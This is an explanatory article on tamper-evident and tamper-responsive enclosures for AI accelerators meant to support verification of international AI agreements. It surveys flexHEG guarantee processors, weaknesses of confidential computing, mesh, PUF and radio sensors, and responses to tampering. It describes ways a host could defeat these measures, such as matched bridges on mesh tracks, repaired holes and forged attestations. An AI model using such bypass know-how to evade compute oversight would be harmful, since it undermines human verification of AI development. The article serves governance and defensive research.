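# Tamper-resistant enclosures for AI accelerators: how they work, what they cost and whether states could defeat them

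## What is a secure enclosure for AI chips, and what would it prove?

A secure enclosure is a physical boundary around computing hardware that records entry, reacts to it, or both. Makers of sealed cryptographic devices have used such boundaries for decades to protect keys. Since 2024, AI governance researchers have proposed putting them around accelerators, the chips (such as GPUs and TPUs) that train and run AI models, to help verify agreements between states. If states agree to limit AI development, each will want evidence of how the others use their chips, and much of that evidence would have to come from the chips themselves or from instruments beside them.

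The host, the state or company that must show it complies, controls the hardware. It owns the building, pays the technicians and keeps the tools, so it can open a machine and alter the meter that counts computations, or copy the key with which a chip signs its reports. The verifier, the body that checks the host, would then receive false figures with valid signatures. In *Part II* of a three-part series on the subject, Petrie and Aarne (2025) note that a domestic regulator can rely on cloud companies as trusted intermediaries, whereas in an agreement between states there may be nobody whom all sides would trust with such a detailed view. As an example of what a company under test may do, they cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in technical changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests.

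Cryptographic proofs that a computation ran as claimed might one day remove the need to trust the hardware. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, says such proofs still cost far too much for AI workloads. It adds that monitoring without hardware security is open to many cheap forms of tampering.

### The hardware inside the boundary

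An AI accelerator sits on a circuit board next to its memory and an ordinary processor. Boards go into a tray, trays slide into a cabinet called a rack, and a group of racks forms a pod. In the Blackwell-generation rack that Petrie and Aarne describe, each tray holds two boards, and each board carries two accelerators, one ordinary processor and two network cards. The rack holds 18 trays, for a total of 72 accelerators. NVIDIA's current model, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors.

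The links between accelerators, called the interconnect, matter as much as the chips. Each accelerator's link to the others in its rack runs at 3.6 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. A pod has 40 racks, and traffic between them goes through the network card at 0.2 terabytes (1.6 terabits) per second. A third, slower network lets operators monitor and manage the machines, so an enclosure must either contain or let through several kinds of connection.

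A large training run spreads over many racks. Meta used 16,000 accelerators to train the largest version of its Llama 3 model in 2024. Each accelerator multiplies matrices, and its work looks much the same in a permitted run as in a forbidden one. Petrie and Aarne therefore emphasize observing how data moves between accelerators. Because these connections matter, a host could deceive a verifier without touching an accelerator. For example, an extra device on a cable could join two clusters that the host has declared separate.

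### Evidence and response

The Center for a New American Security's report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) calls a device tamper-evident if attempts to tamper with it "would leave indelible evidence", as a numbered seal on a cargo container does. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects entry as it happens, usually through electrical measurements, and responds immediately, for instance by erasing its keys. Tamper-resistant means hard to get into, but the term is also used for the whole family of protections. Several of the founding documents instead use "tamper-proof", which describes an aim. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures that exist today, though they find it hard to estimate what each device would cost the attacker.

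How much protection is enough depends on what the host is prepared to do. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects not to be caught. A company under domestic regulation is a mild example, because it fears whistleblowers and so can involve only a few trusted employees. A state secretly violating a treaty it has signed is also a covert adversary, but Petrie and Aarne suppose that it could assign hundreds of specialists to the work. An overt adversary breaks the agreement openly and could assign thousands of people to defeat the protections on its chips.

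Against a covert adversary, an enclosure doesn't have to prevent tampering as long as it reveals it. Suppose a host claims that it trained no model above an agreed size over the past year, and its chips have kept signed records that support the claim. An inspector examines the enclosures. If they are intact, the host could not have reached the instruments inside during that year, and the verifier can rely on the records. If some are broken, the verifier knows to disregard the records from those machines and has grounds to ask why the host opened them.

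The inspector also does not have to examine every machine. If the host has opened 1 per cent of its enclosures and the inspector picks 300 at random, the chance of missing every opened one is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. If skilled repair hides the damage half the time, that chance rises to about 22 per cent. Both are poor odds for a host that needs thousands of altered chips. Petrie and Aarne's standard is accordingly that tampering with a large number of devices must not go undetected. That standard is too weak for protecting secrets, because a thief who wants a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, may need to open only one machine.

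Evidence of tampering cannot enforce a commitment about future use if the host decides to repudiate it. Suppose a host has agreed to keep its chips below a training limit until some future date, then abandons the agreement. Broken seals would no longer deter it, and its engineers could open the enclosures, remove whatever enforces the limit and put the accelerators back to work. Erasing the signing keys would stop the chips from issuing false statements, but they could still compute. For guarantees of this kind, Petrie and Aarne require a response that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can bypass the controls.

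### FlexHEG: a processor and an enclosure

The most developed proposal along these lines is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It combines a guarantee processor, which observes what the accelerator does and checks it against agreed rules, with a secure enclosure around both the processor and the accelerator. The enclosure is meant to stop the host from feeding the processor false readings or disconnecting it. An intact enclosure alone would show only that nobody had tampered with the hardware, not what the accelerator had been doing.

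In the preferred design, the guarantee processor sits on the path that data takes into and out of the accelerator, perhaps inside a modified network card. To check a limit on training, each processor counts the operations that went into an intermediate result and attaches the count to that result as a signed receipt. Later processors add up the receipts, and the last one can certify that training the model took less than the permitted amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or anything about the model's design. Because the guarantee processor is small and simple compared with an accelerator, its maker can publish the whole design for others to audit, which no accelerator company is likely to do with its main product. The guarantee processor and the accelerator could come from different manufacturers.

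The idea grew out of export controls. In January 2024, CNAS proposed enforcing American limits on chip sales by putting a security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would stop the chip from running without current firmware and, where required, a valid licence. CNAS found that commercial chips already had much of the necessary technology and that the main technical challenge was physical protection. It recommended tamper evidence as a feasible next step, adequate wherever inspectors could occasionally look at the hardware, with stronger protection to follow in later generations.

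In August 2024 a memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), asked for much more. Any viable way of bypassing the check, even highly sophisticated physical tampering, had to leave the device permanently useless, and the parties had to be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The memo insisted on prevention because punishment may be pointless if a violation leads to a catastrophe. An interim report later that month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), made self-disablement a fixed part of the design and presented the device as a substitute for the trusted third party that international agreements lack.

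By April 2025 the position had softened. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first paper in a three-part series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, credits the original concept to David Dalrymple, one of its four co-authors. He imagined a chip that would enforce a multilateral ruleset entirely by itself. It would report to no one, and no authority would need to know where it was. He and his co-authors now consider key parts of this probably infeasible, at least for early versions. It would require nearly flawless software and tamper protection, and they see no way to justify such trust in a technology before it has been widely used. Occasional inspections therefore become a practical necessity, and they require a register of who owns the devices and where they are. The memo's design was meant to make both unnecessary.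 In the 2025 version, disablement is optional, and a flexHEG that only verifies is a legitimate design.

Whether verification alone can hold an agreement together depends on the parties' incentives, and the memo's worry about catastrophe remains. In reply, Petrie and colleagues offer a simple game-theoretic model. It assumes that governments put the risk of catastrophe from uncoordinated development at 10 per cent or more and regard victory as at most about one and a half times as good as the existing balance of power. Under those assumptions, an agreement is stable if detection comes early enough to keep a defector's chance of winning the race at 75 per cent or less. A government that valued victory more highly would fall outside the assumptions. The model does show that tamper evidence has to lead to early discovery, so checking a seal once a year could be too infrequent.

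In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 governance mechanisms, Ansari (2026) argues that the right standard is evidence of tampering, similar to the assurance that the International Atomic Energy Agency gives about nuclear material, rather than absolute resistance to tampering. This standard works well against the covert adversary but offers nothing against the overt one. A treaty that relied on it would have to accept that a state could abandon the agreement and still have working chips.

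### Why confidential computing does not fill the gap

Many server chips already support confidential computing, which runs a customer's work in a trusted execution environment. This is an isolated area that keeps code and data out of reach of the machine's other software, including the operating system. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. A company that rents machines in another company's data centre can use this to check that its data is going to the intended chip and software. The same statement seems to offer a verifier a way to check a host.

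In April 2025, NVIDIA's confidential computing did not cover work spread over several machines. The Vera Rubin rack has changed that. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports protection across the ordinary processors, the accelerators and the links between them, with every bus encrypted. But wider coverage does not imply resistance to a person who opens the machine. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) cites NVIDIA's own technical paper on the Hopper and Blackwell generations, which says that their confidential computing is not designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. It concludes that such an attacker could potentially extract the keys on which attestation depends.

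*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) showed that an attacker with physical access to a server and a hobbyist's budget can forge the server's attestations, and can pass NVIDIA's confidential-computing check while running the actual work unprotected. For some years before that, people who relied on these systems could defend them by saying that physical attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment.

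AMD's response, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), announces no plan for a fix because physical attacks fall outside the product's stated protections. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise leaves in place an earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. This position is defensible for the ordinary market. A bank that rents cloud machines worries about other tenants and software it cannot see, and is content to let the cloud company guard the building. In treaty verification, however, the party guarding the building is the one under suspicion. Chuang and colleagues report that, after their disclosure, some users of these systems began checking that the hardware is in a known cloud facility. This check does not help a verifier who distrusts the facility's owner.

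Trusted execution environments have a second shortfall, which better physical protection of the keys would not fix. They make it harder to falsify the record of a workload, but as Petrie and Aarne observe, they do not stop a developer from running other software with no guarantees built in. They can therefore help verify that a host is following a rule but cannot enforce the rule by themselves.

Petrie and Aarne think the existing features may still suffice for domestic regulation, where a large effort to attack them would be hard to hide. They think the features could also serve as a stopgap between states, alongside tamper evidence, additional sensors and intelligence work. An enclosure would supply the physical security that confidential computing assumes, but how good it would have to be is unsettled. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists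 protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, among the open challenges. Ansari finds that the gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could withstand a state with physical access to the machine is narrowing but still substantial.

### Beyond the boundary

An intact enclosure is evidence about the hardware inside it. A host could use the receipts from all its enclosed chips to show that the declared workloads account for the chips' full capacity, leaving no room for a secret training run on those machines. The receipts would not cover machines that the host never declared. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, list the ways a state might evade the system. It might build a hidden data centre with chips that never had an enclosure, or with enclosed chips that it diverted from their declared sites and then tampered with. It might also corrupt the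 manufacturing process, so that a device with an intact seal was compromised from the start.

Aarne and Petrie's remedy is mostly institutional. An international body would oversee production and keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, while national intelligence agencies would look for violations. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would escape, but expect this to matter little for the most powerful models. That holds only while building a dangerous model takes a very large number of chips.

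Secure enclosures would not fix gaps in the rules themselves. A guarantee processor can distinguish two uses only if their computations differ. For example, Petrie and colleagues point out that a system searching software for security flaws does the same work on the chip whether the user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them. Even a simple rule, such as a cap on training computation, has gaps. Ansari's survey lists several, including further training an existing model in a run that stays below the cap, transferring abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, and shifting computation from training to use. A host could do all of these without opening an enclosure or falsifying a signed record.

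## How does an enclosure notice that someone is getting in?

An enclosure can reveal entry through marks that an inspector finds later, or through sensors that measure something an intruder can hardly avoid disturbing, such as the resistance of a fine wire or the radio reflections inside a metal case. But most of these sensors work only while they have power, and in a data centre under verification the host controls the power supply. It therefore matters as much what happens to the evidence when someone cuts the power as how small a hole the sensor can detect.

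All the electronic methods compare a fresh measurement with a reference taken when the enclosure was intact. Heat, vibration and ageing also change the measurement, so the designer has to decide how large a deviation counts as an intrusion. A tighter limit makes it harder for a careful intruder to go undetected but causes more false alarms, for example on hot days.

### Seals, patterned resin and cameras

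The simplest evidence of entry comes from a seal across a joint, which needs no electricity. The seal tears or deforms when someone opens the joint, and an inspector checks that it is whole and carries the expected number. This check fails if someone can make a second seal with the same number. Resin filled with coloured particles is harder to copy. A technician spreads it over a screw or seam and photographs it once it has hardened. At the next visit the inspector takes another photograph, and software compares the two. The particles settle at random, so a forger who breaks the resin would have to put every particle of the replacement in the right place.

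Seals and resin protect only the places they cover. Someone who goes in through a side wall leaves the resin on the lid intact, so the inspector has to examine the walls too. The verifier must also keep the reference photograph out of the host's reach. Neither method records the time of entry, so a broken seal shows only that somebody got in between two visits.

Cameras can narrow this down by recording who approached the hardware and when. However, they need power and miss whatever happens outside their view, and the verifier needs some assurance that the footage is genuine and complete. Petrie and Aarne think data centres could fairly easily adopt the seals and round-the-clock cameras used in nuclear monitoring, since most already have the cameras. They concede that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doubt that a host could defeat the seals on a large share of its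 accelerators unnoticed.

### A mesh of fine tracks

A switch under the lid detects someone lifting the lid, but not drilling through it. Makers of hardware security modules (HSMs), the sealed computers in which banks keep cryptographic keys, therefore line the walls with a security mesh, a pattern of thin conductive tracks that fold back and forth to cover the whole surface. The usual monitor measures the electrical resistance of a track from end to end. The resistance becomes practically infinite if a drill cuts the track, and falls if the drill pushes two tracks together. Thales' *Mesh Sensor*, a circuit that chip designers can build into their own chips, monitors 16 inputs this way, with separate alarms for values that are too low and too high. It detects a change in less than 100 microseconds.

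*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2018) uses the width and spacing of a mesh's tracks to calculate the smallest hole the mesh is certain to detect. If tracks on two layers overlap with no gap, a drill twice as wide as a track must cut at least one of them. If the gaps are as wide as the tracks, the drill has to be three times as wide. Test requirements in the payment-card industry specify tracks about 0.15 millimetres wide, so a mesh without gaps is certain to detect a hole of 0.3 millimetres. Some products are coarser. One HSM from HP Atalla has tracks and gaps a millimetre wide, so only a hole of at least 3 millimetres is certain to cut a track. The hardware researcher jaseg notes in *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild*, a talk based on a survey of about 30 devices, that there is little public information about how such meshes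 are built.

Measuring resistance has another weakness, which is that it gives only one number for the whole track. An intruder can bridge part of the track with something of equal resistance without changing that number, and Immler and colleagues consider such a bypass hard to detect. Some makers respond by varying the track layout from device to device, so that an attacker who has dissected one cannot rely on finding the same pattern in the next.

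Other monitors measure capacitance, the amount of charge that two neighbouring tracks hold at a given voltage. It depends on the distance between the tracks, their shape, the insulation, and any other object nearby. A metal tool can therefore alter the reading before it cuts anything, and an intruder who repairs a track has to restore its surroundings as well as its resistance. The quantities measured are often only a few femtofarads (millionths of a billionth of a farad) and also vary with temperature and humidity, so a capacitive monitor needs better electronics and more carefully set limits than a resistive one.

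### Echoes along a track

Time-domain reflectometry extracts much more information from the same mesh. The monitor sends a very short electrical pulse into a track and records the echoes. On its way the pulse meets a certain impedance, the ratio of its voltage to its current, which depends on the width of the track and on the insulation and metal around it. Where the impedance changes from Z₁ to Z₂, a fraction of the pulse's voltage travels back:

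(Z₂ − Z₁) / (Z₂ + Z₁)

If the impedance drops from 50 to 40 ohms, for instance, about 11 per cent of the pulse returns, upside down. A clean cut reflects the whole pulse. The delay before an echo arrives gives the distance to its source.

Even an undamaged mesh produces many small echoes from its corners and manufacturing flaws. Together they form a fingerprint, which the monitor stores and compares with later measurements. To escape detection, a bridge would need the right length and impedance along its whole course, as well as the right resistance.

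Götte and Scheuermann built such a monitor from standard components costing less than 10 euros (*High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, 2026). Its pulse rise time and time resolution are both better than 200 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), which they call a 25-fold improvement on earlier work. A commenter on Hackaday's article about the device, *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026), points out that expensive laboratory reflectometers have been this good since the 1980s. The advance is mainly in price. An ordinary microcontroller (a small single-chip computer) does the timing, and a chip made for restoring video signals in HDMI cables sharpens the pulse. The mesh can be a standard circuit board, whereas the best commercial meshes are made with specialised processes.

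Signals on a typical circuit board travel at about half the speed of light in a vacuum, or 15 centimetres per nanosecond, so a pulse covers 3 centimetres in the 200 picoseconds that the monitor can resolve. Because an echo has to travel out and back, two disturbances give separate echoes if they are more than about 1.5 centimetres apart along the track. In a mesh with tracks and gaps 0.15 millimetres wide, that length of track takes up 4.5 square millimetres of wall, so the monitor can trace a disturbance to a patch a little over two millimetres across. With a resolution 25 times coarser, the patch would cover more than a square centimetre.

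This limits how well the circuit can separate neighbouring events, but a probe tip much narrower than 1.5 centimetres still causes an echo, so the circuit can sense it. Knowing the position should also help distinguish an intrusion from a change in the weather, because warming affects the entire track, while a probe or a cut affects the echoes from one point onward.

The prototype sensed the touch of an oscilloscope probe, changes in temperature, and slight differences between copies of the same mesh. According to Hackaday, it raises the alarm only after several successive measurements deviate from the fingerprint, which filters out random noise but adds some delay. In the tests, a simple classifier detected every attack, including probing and soldering under magnification.

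Götte and Scheuermann's published design files and data cover about 120 specimens. The test boards have four layers and carry four meshes each, two on either side, and plug into the measuring board at the edge. A computer read the results through a debugging port, and the researchers soldered four different driver chips onto the board by hand to compare them. They tested flat samples on a bench, so the meshes did not enclose a working machine, with its heat, vibration and years of service. The perfect score is also limited by the sample size, because even if each of the 120 specimens had been used for a separate attack, a run without a miss would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5 per cent. The attackers also did not have long to practise against the finished design. Hackaday considers a bypass still possible for someone with great skill and custom equipment.

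### Why most meshes need a battery

A monitor that measures resistance, capacitance or echoes has to keep running when the machine is off, or an intruder could switch off the power, then open and close the case undetected. HSMs therefore contain a battery that powers the monitor and a small memory, which holds the keys only while it has power. If the monitor detects entry, it clears the memory. The keys are also lost if the battery runs out, so a power failure doesn't expose them.

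Immler and colleagues write that the battery adds bulk, narrows the range of temperatures the device can stand and limits how long it can sit in a warehouse. The maker has to arm the monitor at the factory, so it runs during transport, which often exposes the device to more heat, cold and shaking than it will meet in service. Makers therefore send such devices by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs. One IBM module is specified to operate only between 10 and 35 degrees Celsius. In a 2019 conference talk, Immler and colleagues added that the need to save energy leads to crude measurements, and that the whole system may depend on a single vulnerable point on the circuit board, such as the wire that carries the alarm.

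These problems would be worse for AI hardware. A bank can handle an HSM delicately, but a large data centre receives accelerators by the truckload. Each flat battery or rough journey would make a device lose its keys, and the verifier could not tell the accident from an attack.

### A cover that yields a key

Another design doesn't store the key while the power is off, so there is nothing for a battery to protect. Immler and colleagues built a cover that works as a physical unclonable function, or PUF. Each time the device starts, it measures tiny random differences that manufacturing left in the cover and computes a secret key from them. Cutting the cover alters these differences, so the device can no longer compute the right key.

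The cover is a flexible printed circuit about a quarter of a millimetre thick. Sixteen transmitting electrodes on one layer cross sixteen receiving electrodes on another, which makes 256 crossing regions. In each region the tracks overlap at about 1,800 points, which together act as a capacitor of roughly 50 picofarads. Etching is never perfectly even, so neighbouring capacitors differ by less than 132 femtofarads, or about 0.3 per cent.

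To isolate such a small difference, the circuit applies two sine waves of equal size V and opposite phase to a pair of neighbouring transmitters. If their capacitances to a given receiver are C and C + ΔC, the current at that receiver is

I = jωVC − jωV(C + ΔC) = −jωVΔC

Here ω is the angular frequency of the wave, and j represents the quarter-cycle shift between voltage and current in a capacitor. The large common part cancels, leaving only the difference. Because the transmitters work in pairs, the 256 regions yield 128 values. The circuit could read them all in about 38 milliseconds, or in 384 milliseconds if it averages ten readings of each to reduce noise.

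The key must be identical every time, but the measurements always vary. The device first subtracts from each value the average of its group of 16, which removes most of the temperature drift. It then divides the range of possible values into equal intervals and assigns each interval a symbol. Noise could move a value near the edge of one interval into the next, so at the factory the device records how far each value lies from the middle of its interval, and it later corrects new readings by that amount. These records, called helper data, can be stored in ordinary memory because they reveal little about which interval a value is in.

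Immler and colleagues made each interval 6.58 times as wide as the typical noise (its standard deviation). At room temperature, at most one value in a thousand then receives the wrong symbol, but with 128 values, that could still spoil about one start in eight. The device therefore uses an error-correcting code, which can repair a limited number of wrong symbols with the help of extra data stored at the factory. The device then derives the key from the corrected symbols. Immler and colleagues left the details of their code to a later publication, so the 2018 paper does not document the whole chain from cover to key.

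When the device first derives its key, at the factory, it encrypts its sensitive data with the key and then discards it. At each later start it checks the tracks for breaks and short circuits, measures the capacitances, rebuilds the key and decrypts the data. The secrets are then in working memory, where an intruder could try to read them, so the device keeps monitoring the same electrodes while the machine runs. It compares each reading with the one taken at start-up and with the previous one. It also measures the full capacitance of every region and raises an alarm if any region deviates too far from the average, with a suggested limit of 15 per cent. The cover needs power to respond to an attack in progress, but the device can still detect an attack made while the machine was unplugged when it next starts.

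### What a hole does to the key

Damage to the enclosure protects the key only if it ruins enough of it. Otherwise the error correction will repair the key, or an attacker who has read the undamaged values can guess the rest. Immler and colleagues express the loss in bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability in which each additional bit doubles the number of guesses. In measurements on 115 covers, each of the 128 values contributed 5.2 bits at room temperature, or about 665 bits in all. For the device to start at any temperature between −20 and +60 degrees Celsius, the intervals have to be wider, which reduces each value's contribution to 4.18 bits. For an attacker who always tries the most likely symbol first, it is 3.46 bits.

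The tracks are a tenth of a millimetre wide, with gaps of the same width, so a 0.3-millimetre hole always cuts at least one transmitter and one receiver. The cut transmitter spoils all 16 values in its group, and the cut receiver spoils one value in each of the seven other groups. Those 23 spoiled values amount to a loss of about 80 bits, which is too many to guess. In practice the damage tended to spread further, with 47 of the 128 values wrong on one drilled cover and 127 on another.

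Fewer values were wrong when the researchers repaired the tracks they had severed. With a 5-millimetre hole and a repair, 18 values were wrong, a loss of 62 bits, though the researchers had made the task easier by doing some of the repairs before assembly. With a 0.3-millimetre hole and a repair, only eight were wrong. At 3.46 bits each, that leaves a few hundred million combinations, which a computer could try quickly. Immler and colleagues acknowledge that guessing would then be feasible, provided the attacker could obtain the other values through such a small hole. In both cases the separate check on full capacitance still registered a clear deviation. The repaired cover would therefore have set off an alarm, but the loss of the key, which is meant to make the alarm unnecessary, would no longer have reliably stopped the attacker.

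It is hard to make a cover that tolerates everyday temperature changes but still detects a small, well-repaired hole, because both cause small changes in capacitance. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022), a later paper on covers of this type, calls this a dilemma and treats it as the central problem. Finer tracks and materials that are difficult to repair would help. In the 2019 talk, Immler and colleagues described their work as only a tiny step towards enclosures without batteries, and said that standard manufacturing has limits, especially when it comes to repairs.

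X-ray images did not make the key easier to recover. They showed the regular pattern of the mesh clearly, even through the copper shield, but the researchers could not work out the capacitances from them. Each capacitance can be partly predicted from its neighbours. Someone who knew all the values around a destroyed one would face 3.1 to 3.7 bits of uncertainty about it, compared with 5.2 bits without them.

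Petrie and Aarne raise two further concerns about using PUFs for AI hardware. First, generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so they would combine a PUF with sensors that respond in about a millisecond. Second, the rebuilt key passes through wires and circuits that a probe might read. They suggest designing the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the PUF.

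### Radio inside the case

Immler and colleagues' cover measured 14 centimetres on each side. The lid of a full-length rack server has about 17 times that area. A mesh that large costs more, has more room for defects and is awkward to remove for repairs. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) therefore tried to monitor the space inside a server instead of its walls.

They put two antennas in a metal case. One transmits, and the other receives a mixture of signals that have bounced off the walls and components along many paths. An object that enters the case blocks some paths and creates others. The system measures the strength of the received signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz and compares each with a reference. If the strength at one frequency was H₀ and is now H, the deviation is

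d = 1 − 2HH₀ / (H² + H₀²)

d is 0 when nothing has changed and approaches 1 when the two values are very different. If the signal has fallen to half its strength, d is 0.2. Because d depends only on the ratio of the two values, weak frequencies count as much as strong ones. The average of d over all frequencies is the alarm signal.

A robot then lowered metal needles through prepared holes in the lid to simulate an attacker's probe. The system reliably detected needles a tenth of a millimetre thick in an empty aluminium box once they were 16 millimetres deep. It detected almost nothing over roughly the first 10 millimetres, because radio fields are weak close to a metal wall.

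The more telling experiment used a working server, with its fans running and its processors alternating between idle and full load. For ten days the robot inserted a needle 1 millimetre thick to a depth of 40 millimetres. Before starting, the researchers recorded 300 measurements of normal operation and discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that fluctuated most. They then set the alarm limit just high enough to avoid any false alarm in the ten days. The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions with a laboratory instrument, depending on the time, and at 90 to 108 with radio chips that cost less than five dollars each.

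These figures apply only to the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The internal layout left 170 holes that a needle could pass through, and about 50 of them were in a region that the signals hardly reached. The underside of the main board would probably have been another blind spot, since it lies close to the floor of the case. More antennas could reduce such gaps. The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence about normal service, because the researchers chose the limit after seeing the data. An installed system would need a limit fixed beforehand, and it would have to work through temperature changes larger than the swings of somewhat over 20 degrees in this test.

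Staat and colleagues tested only metal needles. They note that a tool made largely of plastic would disturb the signals less, and leave that case to future work. Their system also needs a battery, because an intruder could otherwise act while it was off, and they treat any loss of power as a loss of integrity. But it works in irregular interiors, and the owner can open the case for a repair and then record a new reference, whereas a mesh seldom survives being opened. This is a risk for a verifier, because anyone allowed to record a new reference can also make an alteration part of it.

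Work published in 2025 added a reconfigurable surface, a panel of small elements whose reflections the system can switch electronically. Each setting sends the signals along different paths, so the system can gather varied measurements without sweeping through a wide range of frequencies. This reduced the bandwidth it needed from several gigahertz to 20 megahertz, which allows much simpler radio hardware. The system also coped better with moving fans, which matters for AI servers because many still rely on strong fans.

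### A mesh that moves

The other methods depend on fine structures or precise measurements, but *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2021) describes a coarse mesh that spins around the protected hardware at more than 500 revolutions per minute. To tamper with the moving mesh, an intruder would have to stop it or build tools that rotate with it. An accelerometer on the mesh detects slowing. At 500 revolutions per minute, a sensor 10 centimetres from the axis experiences about 28 times the acceleration of gravity, and if the rotation slows by a tenth, this falls to about 23 times.

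The prototype used ordinary circuit boards and an accelerometer from the car industry, and Götte and Scheuermann judged that this already gave a useful level of security. Rotation protects least near the axis, where the mesh moves slowly and where cables have to enter. The mesh must also keep turning, and an HSM of this kind destroys its contents when it loses power. A spinning cage may suit a small module that holds keys, but it is much harder to imagine one around a rack of accelerators with thick cables and coolant pipes.

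### Comparing the methods

Designers can combine several of these methods so that an intruder has to defeat them all at once. Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for temperature, voltage, laser light and radiation, and would let several of them trigger the response independently, so that the others would still work if one were disabled. Against a covert adversary, the methods differ mainly in whether their evidence survives a period without power. Seals, patterned resin and PUF covers preserve evidence without a battery. The other sensors need a battery, or the verifier has to treat every power interruption as a possible entry.

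| Method | What it measures | What changes on entry | What it can miss | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and patterned resin | Appearance, compared with a number or photograph | Tears, deformation, displaced particles | Entry elsewhere; good forgeries; the time of entry | None |
| Cameras | Activity around the hardware | People and tools appear in the footage | Anything out of view; altered footage | Constant |
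| Mesh, resistance | Resistance of each track | Cut or short-circuited tracks | Holes smaller than the pattern; matched bridges | Constant, usually with a battery |
| Mesh, capacitance | Charge between neighbouring tracks | Cuts, and objects close to the tracks | Changes within the allowance for temperature and humidity | Constant, usually with a battery |
| Mesh, reflectometry | Echoes of a short pulse | New or shifted echoes, with their position | None of the attacks in Götte and Scheuermann's bench tests; a skilled bypass remains possible | Constant for a live alarm |
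| PUF cover | Manufacturing differences in capacitance | Wrong symbols, hence a wrong key | Very small holes; well-repaired ones may cost the key few bits | Only while the machine runs |
| Anti-tamper radio | Radio reflections inside a metal case | Altered signal strength across many frequencies | Areas near walls and in radio shadow; possibly non-metallic tools | Constant, with a battery |
| Moving mesh | Continuity of a coarse mesh and its acceleration | Cut tracks or a change in speed | Entry near the axis | Constant, also for the motor |

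## What should happen when tampering is detected?

When a sensor detects an intrusion, the response can range from leaving a mark for the next inspector to destroying the accelerator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research questions, describes automatic responses from deleting stored secrets to permanent self-destruction. The right choice depends on whether the agreement is meant to provide evidence of past use or to limit future use. More severe responses also do more damage in a false alarm.

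| Response | Purpose | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mark found at the next inspection | Evidence about past use | An inspector examines the unit |
| Missed "all OK" signal | The same evidence, within hours or days | The missing message turns up, or an inspector visits |
| Erasure of keys | Protecting secrets and preventing forged reports | The unit needs new keys, or replacement if its design allows none |
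| Loss of a PUF key that the chip needs to start | The same, plus an obstacle to further use | An undamaged unit can try to start again |
| Permanent disablement | Limits that must hold even if the host abandons the agreement | The host loses the accelerator |

### Signals for the inspector

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts a coin-sized seal on containers of nuclear material, which reveals an entry only when an inspector returns to check it. A false result leads to just one examination, but with yearly visits, inspectors may not discover an entry until almost a year after it happens.

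Regular status messages would shorten the delay before the verifier learns of tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" message, and that the verifier investigate any device that misses its schedule. An intruder then couldn't escape notice by cutting the power or the network cable. An alarm sent only when tampering is detected would be weaker, because the host runs the network and could block it. The device has to include the time or a counter in each "all OK" message and sign it with a key held inside the enclosure. Otherwise, the host could record a good message and replay it.

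Nuclear monitoring already works this way. *Applications of Next Generation Remote Monitoring System Technologies (NGRMS)*, by Schoeneman of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes electronic seals that report their state of health at fixed intervals, typically twice a day. The seal and a separate data collector each keep signed copies of these messages for years, so inspectors can request any that the network lost. If 100,000 AI accelerator enclosures each sent two messages a day and ordinary faults lost one message in 10,000, the verifier would have 20 gaps to explain every day. Stored copies could resolve most of them without a visit.

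*Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, a later Sandia paper by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes a seal that gives a clearer signal. When it detects tampering, the seal destroys its keys and switches to a default key. Its next message still arrives, but the inspectors can see that it uses the default key, so they can distinguish possible tampering from a broken cable.

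These seals also encrypt their messages, so the site operator cannot read them. An AI developer would probably refuse to let unreadable messages leave its data centre. Schoeneman's design avoids this problem for equipment that both sides use. The device signs its messages with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The host could then read an unencrypted status message before passing it on, but could not alter it undetected.

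### Erasing keys

Erasing keys protects the data they encrypt and stops an intruder from signing false reports. Commercial hardware security modules differ greatly in how well they can recover from it. In the installation manual for its 4769 card, IBM (2021) warns that if tampering or an accident triggers any sensor, the card erases its protected memory, including the device key that proves the card is genuine. The card cannot operate without that key, and the key cannot be recovered. Removing the batteries without following the replacement procedure has the same result.

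Thales' Luna modules respond less drastically. According to Thales' *Security in Operation*, most tamper events under the default settings halt the module and lock it until a security officer clears the event, but the stored keys survive. An owner who wants stronger protection can set the module to delete its contents, which can later be restored from a backup. Only a removed or exhausted battery causes deletion regardless of the settings.

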